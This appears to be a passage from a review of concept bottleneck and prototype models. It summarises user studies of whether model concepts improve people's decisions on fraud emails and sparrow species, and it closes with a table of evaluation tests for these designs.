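In the largest recent study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. They ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they told two species of sparrow apart. Each model used a linear classifier and six concepts, a number chosen partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings.

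Bogani and colleagues divided participants into four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's prediction. The third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and see how the prediction changed. Each person classified ten items. The model had classified eight of them correctly and two incorrectly.

On the emails, people without help were right 76 per cent of the time. The other three groups scored 81, 83 and 83 per cent, with no significant differences among them. But concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw only the prediction (*p* = 0.047).

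Across both experiments, adding concepts to the prediction improved accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people interacted with the model. The effect of interaction is hard to interpret, because people who choose to change concepts may be more careful in general. Incorrect concepts may also have reduced trust in the model.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also suggests that people may not use corrections as intended. Participants corrected concepts less often over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or because the novelty had worn off. They also said they gave little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own judgment.

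These linear models are closely related to the distance classifier, but participants saw only the concepts detected in each item. A prototype would also show them which concepts to expect in each class. This might help them notice errors, or lead them to trust the model's classification too readily.

### Tests and designs

| Test | What it measures | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known rules | Whether the memory contains the true rules | Memory Reasoner, on digits |
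| Adding rules during training | Whether the model uses correct rules written by people | Memory Reasoner, on addition |
| Sidechannel Independence Score | How often the side channel leaves the prediction unchanged | Memory Reasoner and other models with side channels |
| Removing important concepts | Whether predictions depend on them | PCX, PCMNet |
| Stability, sparseness, coverage and outlier detection | Whether prototypes are repeatable, concentrated on few concepts and specific to their classes | PCX |
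| The 22 metrics of Schlinge and colleagues | Quality of prototypes and their visualisations, without user ratings | ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, PIP-Net |
| Random concept errors | Accuracy when activations are wrong | Distance classifier |
| Corrections per mistake | How far mistakes are from the right class | Distance classifier |
| Guessing the prediction | Whether people can infer the model's answer from what they see | ProtoPNet, ProtoConcepts and other part-prototype models |
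| Making decisions with the model | Whether concepts improve people's accuracy | Concept bottleneck models without prototypes |
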